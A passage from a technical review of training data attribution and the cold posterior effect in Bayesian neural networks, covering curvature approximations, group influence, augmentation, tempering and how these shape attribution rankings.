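Damping can also compensate for a poor estimate of the Hessian. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested how much the quality of this estimate matters. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, varied the depth, width and training time, and introduced the usual approximations one at a time: using the Gauss–Newton matrix, treating each layer separately, and using K-FAC, the forerunner of EK-FAC. Better approximations consistently gave better influence scores. Most of the error came from K-FAC's estimates of the curvature along each direction, which EK-FAC corrects.

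K-FAC estimates the curvature of a direction by multiplying the average squared input to a layer by the average squared gradient at its output, as if the two were independent. Suppose the squared input and squared gradient are both 1 on the same 1% of examples and 0 on all others. K-FAC then estimates a curvature of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, although the average of the product is 0.01. Without damping, the estimated influence of an example that acts through this direction is 100 times too large. With a damping of 0.01, it is only about twice too large. A higher LDS at stronger damping may therefore reflect a smaller effect of curvature errors, and need not mean that the more heavily damped influence is a better target.

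The correction may matter less in larger models with compressed gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues found that it did not clearly improve attribution in their GPT-2-type language models, and they used plain K-FAC.

### Groups of similar examples

Damping is sometimes less important than the assumption that a group's influence is the sum of its members' scores. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, retrained small models without groups of similar examples, usually 400 at a time, and measured the change in average test loss. They compared ordinary summed influence scores with an estimate that adds a term for interactions between the removed examples. For two-layer networks on two image datasets, they varied the damping from 0.005 to 0.1. The estimate with interactions hardly changed over this range, and the ordinary sum was only somewhat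 less stable.

Adding the interaction term made a much bigger difference. It raised the rank correlation with retraining in all six combinations of dataset and model, by up to 0.67. In some of the harder cases, the ordinary sum had almost no correlation with the true effects.

The interaction term matters because it grows with the square of the group's size when the examples all push the weights the same way. Suppose removing one example raises the loss by 0.001, with a second-order correction of 0.000005. For 400 identical examples, the first-order effects add up to 0.4, but the correction is 0.8. The LDS seldom tests this case because its random subsets rarely leave out most of such a group. Someone who removes the top-ranked examples for a harmful answer may be removing such a group.

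Heo and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5% of about 270,000 examples. Over seven tasks, the model averaged 57.3 points with the examples that had the highest individual scores, 63.0 with random examples and 66.9 with examples chosen by the new estimate. On a test of school mathematics, it scored 19.4 points with the highest-scoring examples and 46.8 with random ones. In the team's experiments with small networks, the highest-scoring examples came from only a few classes, which may explain the result. Even a correct ranking of individual examples can therefore be a poor predictor of their combined effect.

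### How far attribution methods agree

The most direct evidence about whole rankings in language models comes from *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), which compared twelve methods with each other on seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned each model on five datasets and ranked 1,000 random documents per dataset and model. Four of the methods used gradients, one with a Hessian correction. The others compared documents by the model's internal states, by text embeddings from separate models, or by shared words. The comparison did not include the local BIF.

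The rank correlation between gradient similarity and the Hessian-based scores was negligible. This is relevant to the BIF because gradient similarity is the limit of very strong damping, while the Hessian-based scores use weaker damping. The embedding methods were the only family whose members clearly agreed with each other, including on a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list.

Yet Schoenegger and Roth found that gradient similarity and Hessian-based scores predicted each other well. They trained a separate classifier for each query to predict which of two documents one method would rank higher, using only the difference between the other method's scores for those documents. Adam-adjusted gradients, which are rescaled as in the Adam optimizer, and the Hessian-based scores predicted each other with an accuracy of about 0.67 to 0.76 on most tasks, but only 0.56 on a general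 instruction dataset.

Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the two methods keep much of the same information about pairs of documents. The classifier in the test has a single weight, which can be negative, so it does equally well if one ranking is the reverse of the other. For one query, let τ now be the share of document pairs that two methods put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The classifier's accuracy is about (1 + |τ|)/2, so an accuracy of 0.7 requires a |τ| of about 0.4. If τ itself averages close to zero, the methods must agree for some queries and rank the documents in roughly opposite orders for others.

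Correcting for curvature may therefore reverse many rankings in real language models, as it can in the two-weight example. The evidence is indirect, because the Hessian-based scores came from a rough closed-form approximation with a single damping constant, and the fine-tuning changed only small added matrices instead of all the weights. Scores from a different approximation could agree better with gradient similarity.

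Different families of methods agreed even less. Schoenegger and Roth looked for the document on which two methods' lists of the five most similar training examples overlapped most. Even in these best cases, raw gradients and a standard word-matching method shared only one or two of the five on the fact-tracing, mathematics and coding data. Gradients and text embeddings shared four on the fact-tracing and coding data and two on the mathematics data. Changing the method can therefore replace most of the top five, but the comparison does not show how many would change if only the temperature changed.

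## Why do Bayesian neural networks often predict better when cold, and is data augmentation the cause?

No single temperature stands out on attribution benchmarks, but researchers have debated since 2020 which one gives the best predictions in Bayesian neural networks. These networks often predict better at temperatures below 1, which is called the cold posterior effect. In the best-studied case, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, nearly all of the effect comes from data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. Cold posteriors can also help without augmentation, for instance when the training set is small or the posterior approximation is crude.

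### The 2020 experiments

A Bayesian neural network predicts by averaging the class probabilities of many networks drawn from the posterior. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, tested how these averages depend on temperature. They trained ResNet-20, a convolutional network, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and CNN-LSTM, which classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, on 20,000 reviews. Every weight had a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the temperature applied to both the prior and the likelihood. They sampled with a relative of SGLD that uses momentum, and averaged 27 networks for the images and 7 for the reviews.

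On CIFAR-10, accuracy and average test loss both improved considerably once the temperature fell below 0.1. Even at a temperature of 0.0001, the averaged predictions beat both those at T = 1 and those of a single network trained in the ordinary way, which classified 92.2% of the test images correctly. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues later reran the image experiment with the same code and got 87.5% accuracy at T = 1 and 91.1% at T = 0.1. On the film reviews, Wenzel and colleagues found the best predictions at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

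Cold posteriors were already common in practice. Wenzel and colleagues list earlier papers that used temperatures from 1/5 to below 0.001, in one case because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

### Why T = 1 should predict best

Suppose the model and the prior are right, in the sense that nature draws the weights from the prior and then draws the labels from the model with those weights. Given the training data D, the probability of label y for a new input x is then exactly the posterior average at T = 1, p(y|x, D). Someone who predicts with other probabilities q(y) has an expected loss of

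−Σ_y p(y|x, D) log q(y)

which is lowest when q equals p. Another temperature may do better on a particular dataset by luck, but none can do better on average.

This can fail, as a coin example shows. Suppose every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, and the first toss comes up heads. The ordinary posterior gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. At T = 0.1, the single toss counts as ten, and the probability rises to 11/12. If the prior is right, the next toss will be heads two times in three, and the expected loss is 0.64 at T = 1 and 0.89 at T = 0.1. But if every coin has two identical sides, the next toss always repeats the first, and the loss is 0.41 at T = 1 and 0.09 at T = 0.1. The cold posterior then predicts better because the model allowed for randomness that these coins do not have.

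A consistent gain from cooling therefore points to a fault in the likelihood, the prior or the sampling. Wenzel and colleagues checked the sampling first. They generated data from small networks with weights drawn from the prior, so that T = 1 had to be best on average. Their sampler performed best at T = 1, and so did Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slower method that uses the whole dataset at every step and corrects for its step size. On the real data, temperatures below 1 remained best at every batch size they tried. Izmailov and colleagues were less confident in the sampler, because large steps and small batches tend to widen the sampled distribution, and cooling could offset this. But their reruns suggest that this was not the main cause on CIFAR-10, since the effect disappeared when they kept the sampler and turned off data augmentation.

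### Curated labels

In 2020 Laurence Aitchison attributed the better predictions of cold posteriors to the way benchmark datasets are assembled. In his model, several labellers judge each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. With S labellers, each label represents S matching judgements, so its likelihood is p(y|x, w)^S, which amounts to a temperature of 1/S. Suppose there are two classes and each labeller has an 80% chance of choosing "cat" for a picture. Three labellers all choose "cat" with probability 0.512 and all choose the other class with probability 0.008. If the picture enters the dataset, it therefore has a 98.5% chance of being labelled "cat", and a model that puts that chance at 80% overestimates the label noise.

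Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) tested this account in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, using CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Both datasets were curated, and CIFAR-10's labellers were told to leave out doubtful images. Yet without augmentation, T = 1 was close to the best temperature on both.

The team then simulated stricter curation, using a trained network's predictions in place of labellers. Curating only the training images produced no cold posterior effect, but curating both the training and test images did. One reason may be that curation removes ambiguous test images, on which confident predictions are risky. Curation can therefore cause the effect in principle, but these results give little reason to think it did so on CIFAR-10. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) also describes curation as only a partial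 explanation.

### Poor priors

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior was causing the cold posterior effect. When they drew random weights from the prior, a typical ResNet-20 put nearly all the CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes, which would be unexpected of a sensible classifier. The effect was also stronger in larger networks, where the prior has more influence relative to the data. But it persisted at every prior variance they tried.

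Shrinking the training set also increases the prior's influence, because the log-likelihood is a sum over all the examples while the prior counts only once. Noci and colleagues trained on random subsets of SVHN, from 4,096 to 32,768 images, without augmentation and with the same number of updates. Cold posteriors predicted better on these subsets, and their advantage grew as the subsets shrank. Curation cannot explain this, because a random subset is as curated as the full dataset and should have the same best temperature.

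Noci and colleagues take this as strong evidence against the prior, but it is not conclusive. A likelihood that assumes too much noise also does the most damage when data are scarce, because it gives the few examples too little weight relative to the prior. A large dataset outweighs the prior even when each example counts for less.

Changing the shape of the prior can improve predictions, but it does not always weaken the cold posterior effect. In 2021 Vincent Fortuin and colleagues tried heavy-tailed priors, which allow occasional large weights. According to Noci and colleagues, these priors improved the predictions of fully connected networks and weakened the effect. In convolutional networks, priors that correlate neighbouring weights also improved predictions, but Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior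 effect* that these priors made the effect larger on CIFAR-10.

The effect in the fully connected networks was also small, at about 0.25 percentage points of accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022, *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*). Izmailov and colleagues, using HMC at T = 1 on the film reviews, found that three types of prior gave similar accuracies of 86.3%, 86.6% and 86.9%.

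### Misjudged label noise

Also in 2020, Ben Adlam and colleagues found a cold posterior effect in Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula and so involves no sampling error. The effect appeared when the model assumed more noise than the data contained. For normally distributed noise, if the true variance is 1 and the model assumes 4, each observation gets a quarter of the weight it should. Raising the likelihood to the fourth power, which is a temperature of 1/4, restores the correct weight.

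A regression model has a setting for the noise, but a standard classifier has none. Kapoor and colleagues calculated how much noise it assumes. Suppose that, before seeing an image's label, every combination of class probabilities is equally likely. With C classes, one label then raises the expected probability of the observed class from 1/C to 2/(C + 1). For 100 classes this is only about 2%, on an image whose label the model has just seen. If temperature applies to the likelihood alone, the label counts 1/T times, and the expected probability becomes

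(1 + 1/T)/(C + 1/T)

At T = 0.01 this is 50.5%. The coin example uses the same calculation with two classes. Real networks do not start from equally likely combinations, so the figures only illustrate the problem.

Kapoor and colleagues then built the assumption of clean labels into the model. Their noisy Dirichlet model favours weights that make confident predictions on the training images, regardless of which class is predicted. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with augmentation, the standard likelihood did best at T = 0.001, while the noisy Dirichlet model performed about equally well at all temperatures, including T = 1.

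This shows that a different assumption about noise can replace cooling, though researchers must still choose the new model's noise parameter, which the team set to one in a million. The standard likelihood's tolerance for noise doesn't explain the effect by itself. That tolerance is the same when augmentation is off, but T = 1 is then close to the best temperature on CIFAR-10.

### Underfitting

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues more generally that a cold posterior effect always implies underfitting, meaning that the T = 1 posterior fits the data less closely than it should.

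Plummer's identity, which links changes with temperature to covariances, helps explain why Bayesian neural networks often predict better when cold. Applied to the total training loss with a fixed prior, it implies that cooling always improves the average fit to the training data. If cooling also improves predictions on test data, then the original posterior fit both the training and test data less well than it could have.

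Underfitting at T = 1 is compatible with most of the other explanations. A prior that favours the wrong functions can cause it, and so can a likelihood that assumes too much noise. Anyone who wants to repair the model still has to find out which part is causing the underfitting.

### Switching augmentation off

Wenzel and colleagues used standard augmentation on the CIFAR-10 images. They flipped each image left to right at random, added a four-pixel border, and cropped it back to its original size at a random position. The label stayed the same, and the network saw a new version of each image on each pass through the data. They did not augment the film reviews.

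Izmailov and colleagues used Wenzel and colleagues' code to run the image experiment with and without these alterations. They also compared two ways of normalizing signals inside the network, batch normalization and filter response normalization. Of the two, only batch normalization makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch, which complicates the likelihood.

| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Test loss, T = 1 | Test loss, T = 0.1 |
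|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | on | 87.46% | 91.12% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | on | 85.47% | 89.63% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | off | 86.93% | 85.20% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | off | 84.27% | 80.84% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

With data augmentation, cooling raises accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Without it, cooling lowers accuracy by 1.7 points under batch normalization and 3.4 points under filter response normalization. The type of normalization doesn't change whether cooling helps or hurts.

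The table also shows that augmentation adds only 0.5 to 1.2 points at T = 1 but 5.9 to 8.8 points at T = 0.1. The network apparently needs a colder posterior to learn much from the altered images. The results come from single chains at two temperatures, so they do not locate the best temperature, but the reversal is large and appears in both accuracy and loss.

Izmailov and colleagues also ran HMC without augmentation on 512 specialized processors. For CIFAR-10, this took more computation than 60 million passes of ordinary training. At T = 1, the sampled networks together predicted better than an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. The team concluded that the cold posterior effect was largely an artifact of augmentation.

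Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test in 2020 on a modified ResNet, without the techniques that interfere with the likelihood. They called the result slightly inconclusive but judged that the cold posterior effect remained. Izmailov and colleagues judged from the same plots that T = 1 was nearly optimal, and the newer runs support their reading. Noci and colleagues also found that T = 1 was close to optimal on CIFAR-10 and SVHN without augmentation, and that adding augmentation produced a clear cold posterior effect on both datasets.

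### Why altered copies do not form a likelihood

For any given weights, the likelihoods of all the possible labels of an image must add up to 1, because exactly one label is correct. The usual way of augmenting breaks this rule. A sampler that picks a random copy at each step follows, on average, the gradient of the mean log-probability over all the copies. If an image has K possible copies x_1 to x_K, its label contributes the factor

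Π_j p(y|x_j, w)^(1/K)

to the posterior, which is the geometric mean of the label's probabilities.

Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one copy of a cat picture and 0.5 on another. The geometric mean is 0.67 for "cat" and 0.22 for "not cat", a total of 0.89. If the network gave both copies the same probabilities, the total would be 1. The total therefore depends on the image and the weights, and these numbers don't form a probability distribution over labels.

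Treating each augmented copy as a separate observation would restore a proper likelihood, but it would wrongly assume that somebody had labelled every copy independently, when one person labelled the original once. Nabarro and colleagues add that an image can have infinitely many crops or rotations, in which case the copies would completely overwhelm the prior.

Kapoor and colleagues focus on the exponent 1/K, which is what a temperature of K would produce if the K copies were separate observations. The usual method therefore in effect heats the posterior of the enlarged dataset. Setting T = 1/K would cancel the heating, but this is right only if the copies are independent. If the alterations left the image unchanged, the K copies would carry only the information of one image, and the exponent 1/K would be correct. In general, the K copies should count as between one and K images.

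### Valid likelihoods for augmented images

If the cold posterior effect occurs because the averaged probabilities don't add up to 1, correcting them should make the effect disappear. Nabarro and colleagues tried two corrections. The first averages the network's probabilities over the copies before taking the logarithm. For the cat picture this gives 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1. The second averages the logits, the raw outputs that the network converts into probabilities. This gives 0.75 and 0.25, the same as rescaling the geometric means to add up to 1.

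One experiment trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and compared averaging logits with averaging probabilities over augmented copies of each image. Each method was tested with eight fixed copies per image, which makes the likelihood exact, and with eight random copies drawn each time, which closely approximates the likelihood over all possible copies. The cold posterior effect persisted in every combination except averaging logits over fixed copies, which predicted much worse than the others. Averaging probabilities over random copies gave the best result, at a temperature of 0.001. Without augmentation, the effect was minimal.

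Nabarro and colleagues infer that an invalid likelihood does not cause the cold posterior effect. They also reverse the argument of Izmailov and colleagues. They argue that because augmentation improves predictions, a model that includes it is probably closer to the truth, so the effect in that model needs explaining. The absence of the effect without augmentation may be the artifact.

The experiment is good evidence against the broken sum as the cause, but it does not test whether the usual method gives the images too little weight. Both repaired likelihoods still count each image as one observation, however many copies the network sees, so they would not correct that fault.

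### Correlated copies

Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, worked out the right weight for a simple case. The task is to estimate an unknown mean from measurements with variance σ². Augmentation makes B copies of each measurement and adds fresh noise with variance σ_η² to each copy. Copies of the same measurement are correlated, but the analyst treats them all as independent. Bachmann and colleagues prove that tempering the likelihood corrects this error exactly if the temperature is

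T* = (σ_η² + Bσ²)/(σ_η² + σ²)

With σ² = σ_η² = 1 and B = 10, T* is 5.5, so ten copies count as about 1.8 independent ones. The posterior is hot because T* is above 1. But the usual software counts one observation per image rather than B, which already divides the weight of each copy by B. By that convention the same posterior has a temperature of T*/B = 0.55, which is cold. Whether augmentation calls for a hot or a cold posterior therefore depends on how the software counts the data.

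In this example, cooling corrects for a model that assumes too much noise, as in Adlam and colleagues' regression. The usual convention treats the ten copies as one observation with a variance of 2, but their average has a variance of 1.1. Cooling to 0.55 reduces the assumed variance to 1.1. The copies add no information beyond the original measurement, which has a variance of 1 and is a slightly better guide to the mean than their average.

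The correlation between augmented copies of an image depends on how similarly the network responds to them. If it responds identically to every copy, the copies together provide exactly as much evidence as one image, and T = 1 in the usual convention is correct. Bachmann and colleagues tested this prediction with convolutional layers designed to treat flipped and rotated images alike. Adding rotations by multiples of 90° to the usual flips and crops made the best temperature much lower for an ordinary ResNet-20, but hardly changed it for a network with these layers.

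They then used only flips and 90° rotations, and made the network almost completely insensitive to them. Predictions at T = 1 were nearly as good as those at the best temperature, even with augmentation on. Adding small random rotations of up to about 10°, to which the network was sensitive, moved the best temperature away from 1 again. These experiments are the best evidence for a mechanism, because they change the size of the effect without switching augmentation off.

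The theory's exact correction holds only for simple models. In the general case of partly correlated copies, tempering reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The theory also puts the best temperature, in the usual convention, between 1/B and 1, where B is the number of passes through the data. Wenzel and colleagues' experiment used 1,500 passes, so the lower limit is about 0.0007, but their predictions at T = 0.0001 were still better than at T = 1. The theory doesn't explain why such extreme cooling did so little harm, though the result doesn't contradict it, because the theory concerns the best temperature.

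Bachmann and colleagues also compared tempering the likelihood alone with tempering the whole posterior. The best temperature was the same in both cases, which suggests that the prior is not the main problem when augmentation causes the effect.

### Crude approximations to the posterior

Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, found cold posterior effects without any data augmentation. They compared seven low-compute methods of approximating the posterior on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tested each method with four families of prior, including heavy-tailed ones, and at temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth.

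The approximation method mattered far more than the prior, as the curves for the four priors mostly overlapped. The effect was strong in mean-field variational methods, which replace the posterior with an independent normal distribution for each weight. It varied between measures and datasets for the Laplace approximation, which fits one normal distribution around a trained network. It was weaker in methods that train several networks together and push them apart.

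A likely reason is that mean-field methods ignore the correlations between weights. Cheng and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Odgers and colleagues, showing that these methods can overestimate the uncertainty of predictions and that cooling partly compensates. In that case the cold distribution may approximate the ordinary posterior better than the uncooled one does, and its success is not evidence that the ordinary posterior predicts badly.

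Cheng and colleagues' results do not overturn the earlier findings about priors, because they varied the prior's shape but not its width, and did not use HMC or the samplers of the earlier studies. Fortuin's team had found that heavy tails had an effect with such a sampler, but that the choice of prior mattered little with mean-field methods. The prior's influence may therefore be visible only when the approximation to the posterior is good enough.

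### How much of the effect augmentation explains

For image classifiers sampled on the full CIFAR-10 training set, augmentation accounts for essentially all of the measured advantage of T = 0.1 over T = 1. Izmailov and colleagues, Noci and colleagues, and Nabarro and colleagues all found little or no effect on that dataset without augmentation, but they disagree about what this means. The repaired likelihoods make the broken sum an unlikely cause. The noisy Dirichlet model and the experiments with insensitive networks both suggest that the usual method gives each label too little weight.

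Noci and colleagues' conclusion that augmentation is not necessary fits with this, because it rests on different conditions (small subsets, simulated curation and a toy dataset). Izmailov and colleagues found another exception when they trained small networks on clean digits without augmentation and tested them on digits with added noise. Accuracy fell much faster at T = 1 than in ordinary training, and cooling to T = 0.001 closed the gap.

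Results on the film reviews conflict. Wenzel and colleagues found a clear cold posterior effect without augmentation, with an accuracy of 81% and a loss of 0.45 at T = 1. Izmailov and colleagues ran the same code with its default settings and got 85.5% and 0.35. They also ran HMC at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and loss. The HMC runs used a prior variance of 1/50 instead of 1, so they do not repeat the original experiment exactly. The different results from the same code remain unexplained. Noci and colleagues count the reviews as evidence that augmentation is unnecessary for the effect, but Kapoor and colleagues reject this because of the HMC runs.

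Augmentation's share of the effect varies across these cases. In November 2026 Cheng and colleagues still listed the likelihood, the prior and the approximation as competing explanations. The best temperature for prediction depends on all three, on the size of the training set, and on how closely the test data resemble the training data.

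## Do these findings carry over to attribution?

Cold posteriors often predict better, but this gives little guidance for attribution, where published studies use posteriors much hotter than T = 1. Averaging predictions and computing covariances depend on different properties of a posterior, so a temperature can improve one without improving the other. Data augmentation does matter for attribution, because it changes how much each image counts and which loss the trained network minimized. Label smoothing, also common, matters for a similar reason, since it changes the training loss too.

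### Hot posteriors around a trained network

Dividing the number of examples n by nβ gives the temperature of each published run:

| Experiment | n | nβ | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreer and colleagues, ImageNet | 1.28 million | 10 | 128,000 |
| Same study, CIFAR-10 | 47,500 | 200 | 240 |
| Same study, Wikipedia fine-tuning | 4,096 | 800 | 5 |
| Keenan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 backdoors | 2,500 | 100 | 25 |
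| Same study, language-model backdoors | 4,096 | 10 | 410 |

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* set nβ to 1,000, which gives a temperature above 1 for any dataset with more than 1,000 examples. The temperature figures for language models assume that the loss on each sequence is a negative log-probability, which requires summing the token losses. Keenan and colleagues averaged the token losses during sampling, so the effective temperature for a 100-token response was about 41,000.

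Yet these posteriors are not especially wide. In the CIFAR-10 attribution run, localization limits the standard deviation of each weight to 0.01. Wenzel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 posterior at T = 0.0001 has the same standard deviation along flat directions, because they tempered the prior, which had variance 1, as well as the likelihood. The two posteriors differ along sharp directions: if the mean loss has a curvature of 1, the attribution posterior is about 220 times as wide as the cold one. The attribution posterior's precision (one over the variance) in that direction is 10,200, of which localization supplies 10,000 and the data only 200.

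Both choices can be reasonable. Wenzel and colleagues centred their prior at zero, so their networks could learn about the images only through the likelihood. If the likelihood gives each label too little weight, cooling helps. The local BIF instead centres its localization term on trained weights that already fit the labels. As γ grows, the average prediction approaches that of the trained network at any temperature, so giving the data little weight need not reduce accuracy much.

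Attribution also needs losses that vary enough to measure. Sampling the CIFAR-10 posterior at T = 1 with the same damping ratio would require an nβ of 47,500 and a γ of about 2.4 million, which would limit the standard deviation of each weight to 0.0006. Such small variation would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but Kreer and colleagues ran their language-model speed comparison in bfloat16, a compact number format. If a program also stores the losses in bfloat16, a loss near 3 can change only in steps of about 0.016, and smaller variations are lost.

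Batch noise is another obstacle. If the gradients of individual images have a variance of 10 along some sharp direction, batch noise would add 0.1% to the noise that SGLD injects at the published CIFAR-10 settings, and 23% at T = 1 with the step size reduced in proportion. A hot posterior is easier to sample, but it is also wider, so second-order terms can change the scores.

### Does a temperature that predicts better also attribute better?

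The temperature that gives the most accurate average prediction may not be the right one for attribution, although a posterior that predicts well might give more trustworthy covariances because it seems to describe better which networks the data support. Kreer and colleagues expect the BIF to forecast retraining results because, they reason, ordinary training behaves roughly like drawing a network from a posterior. If so, the right temperature is the one at which the posterior responds to the data as retrained networks do.

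The mathematics also separates the two. For a narrow normal posterior with covariance Σ centred at w*, the average of a function f, such as the probability of the correct label, is approximately

E[f] ≈ f(w*) + ½ tr(H_f Σ)

where H_f is the Hessian of f. The slope of f drops out because steps in opposite directions cancel. In the covariance of two losses, the slopes provide the leading term, g_qᵀΣg_i. Cooling can therefore improve the average prediction through the curvature of f while leaving the first-order ranking of the training examples unchanged.

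Suppose one weight sets the log-odds of the correct label and its trained value is 2. If the weight's posterior standard deviation is 1, the average probability of the correct label is about 0.84. Cooling the posterior by a factor of 100, with the damping ratio fixed, reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 and raises the average to 0.88. The first-order covariances all shrink by the same factor of 100, so the ranking of the training examples stays the same.

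In Wenzel and colleagues' experiments, full tempering kept the damping ratio at 1/50,000, so the first-order formula gives the same ranking of training examples at every temperature, even though cooling made the predictions more accurate. However, the formula describes only a small region around one solution, and their sampler could move between distant solutions.

The ranking of training examples can also change when the best temperature for prediction stays the same. In Bachmann and colleagues' experiments, that temperature was the same for both kinds of tempering, but cooling the likelihood alone also lowers the damping ratio. In the earlier two-weight model, a lower damping ratio shifts responsibility from example A to example B, which acts through the flat direction.

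Even on the same posterior, the usual measure of prediction differs from the quantity that the BIF explains. Researchers who study prediction average the probabilities of many networks and then take the logarithm. The BIF explains the average of the individual networks' losses. If p_q is the probability a network gives to the correct answer on the query, the sensitivity of the combined prediction's loss is

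d(−log E[p_q])/ds_i = β Cov(p_q, ℓ_i)/E[p_q]

The two sensitivities can have opposite signs. Take three equally probable networks at β = 1:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer on the query | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Loss on the training example | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Giving the example more weight makes network 2 more likely. The average query loss falls at a rate of 0.18, mainly because network 3, which has a very high loss, becomes less likely. But the loss of the combined prediction rises at a rate of 0.04, because network 1 loses even more probability than network 3. Mlodozeniec and colleagues make the related point that an example can greatly change the distribution of outcomes across repeated training runs without necessarily changing the mean.

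None of the studies discussed so far measured both prediction and training data attribution across temperatures. The cold posterior papers measured prediction, while Kreer and colleagues measured only attribution in their sweeps. Their CIFAR-10 sweep used only hot temperatures, from about 16 to 475.

Keenan and colleagues varied the temperature T from 0.25 to 250 on a CIFAR-10 model with a backdoor. All four versions of their method detected the backdoor well when γ was above 1,000. This suggests that detection does not depend on a narrow range of temperatures, but they did not test how well the posterior predicts or how temperature changes which training images are held responsible.

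The missing comparison would need little new computation. Kreer and colleagues' sampler records the losses on 10,000 test images at every draw. If these are ordinary log losses, exp(−loss) is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Averaging this probability over the draws would show how well each posterior in the sweep predicts, which could then be compared with its attribution score.

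### Ten altered copies of one image

With augmentation, it is unclear how many training examples an image and its altered copies should count as. Suppose an image has K = 10 copies that together count as m examples. Averaging the losses of the copies gives m = 1, and treating each copy as a separate example gives m = 10. In the earlier example of correlated copies, m was about 1.8.

Let ḡ be the average gradient over the ten copies. The image's total gradient is then mḡ. If every image has ten copies and β stays the same, the effective sample size grows from nβ to m·nβ. The larger gradient and the narrower posterior cancel, and the image's score is to first order

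−(1/nβ) g_qᵀ(H̄ + (γ/(m·nβ))I)⁻¹ ḡ

where H̄ is the Hessian of the mean loss over all the copies. The count m therefore affects the score only by reducing the damping ratio.

Applied to the two-weight model, with γ = 100 and an original nβ of 1,000, the three ways of counting give:

| Ten copies count as | Effective sample size | Image's gradient | Damping ratio | B's share of the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
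| 1 example | 1,000 | ḡ | 0.1 | 50% |
| 1.8 examples | 1,800 | 1.8ḡ | 0.055 | 62% |
| 10 examples | 10,000 | 10ḡ | 0.01 | 83% |

The last column divides the blame between A and B only. Counting the copies as ten examples has the same effect as weakening localization tenfold, so it shifts blame towards examples that act through flat directions. If every image has the same number of copies and the analyst tunes nβ as a single number, as Kreer and colleagues do, the count doesn't change the posterior or the ranking.

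Unequal numbers of copies affect attribution more directly. Suppose two images would be equally influential without augmentation, but one has ten copies and the other is not augmented. In a large dataset, these copies barely change the posterior. The augmented image accounts for 50% of the pair's combined influence if its copies count as one example, about 64% if they count as 1.8 examples, and 91% if they count as ten.

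*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) uses the classical influence function to score original and altered images separately. These scores can show which alterations help or hurt, but a single copy's score may be a poor guide to the image's overall effect. In the two-weight model at a damping ratio of 0.01, a copy with the gradient (1, 1) has an influence of 5.99 and one with the gradient (1, −1) has an influence of −4.01. Their average is 0.99, the same as for example A, because the movements along the flat direction cancel.

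Counting the copies of an image as one averaged example seems the best choice for explaining an ordinarily trained network. Training shows the network one copy of each image per pass, so the image contributes once per pass, however many copies are possible. Removing the image from the dataset also removes all its copies. Counting the copies as more than one example is useful for estimating how much evidence the labels provide, which is the issue in the cold posterior debate.

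*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* similarly averages over the random noise that image generators learn to remove. For CIFAR-10, it computes gradients of the loss averaged over 250 random samples. The order of averaging and squaring matters in methods that estimate curvature from squared gradients, such as EK-FAC. If two copies have slopes of 1 and −1, averaging before squaring gives a curvature of 0, whereas squaring first gives 1.

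### Augmentation in the published runs

Sampling with altered images instead of the originals changes the loss in the exponent, and therefore the posterior. It is unclear which posterior Kreer and colleagues sampled for CIFAR-10. They adopted the network and training settings from *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024), a recipe for very fast training. That recipe flips images left to right and shifts them by up to two pixels in each direction, which gives 50 possible versions of each image. Kreer and colleagues don't mention either alteration, for training or for sampling.

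If the training images were augmented, the network that supplied the scores saw at most eight versions of each image, one in each pass through the data. The networks retrained for the benchmark made only one pass, so they saw a single version of each image. The benchmark would then provide little evidence about how to count many copies.

Keenan and colleagues state that they used no augmentation, but they took their image models pretrained from BackdoorBench, a public collection of models with backdoors. They do not say whether the original training used augmentation. They also sampled using held-out test images instead of training images. This suits their aim of detecting abnormal behaviour, but it defines a different posterior from the one needed to trace that behaviour to training data.

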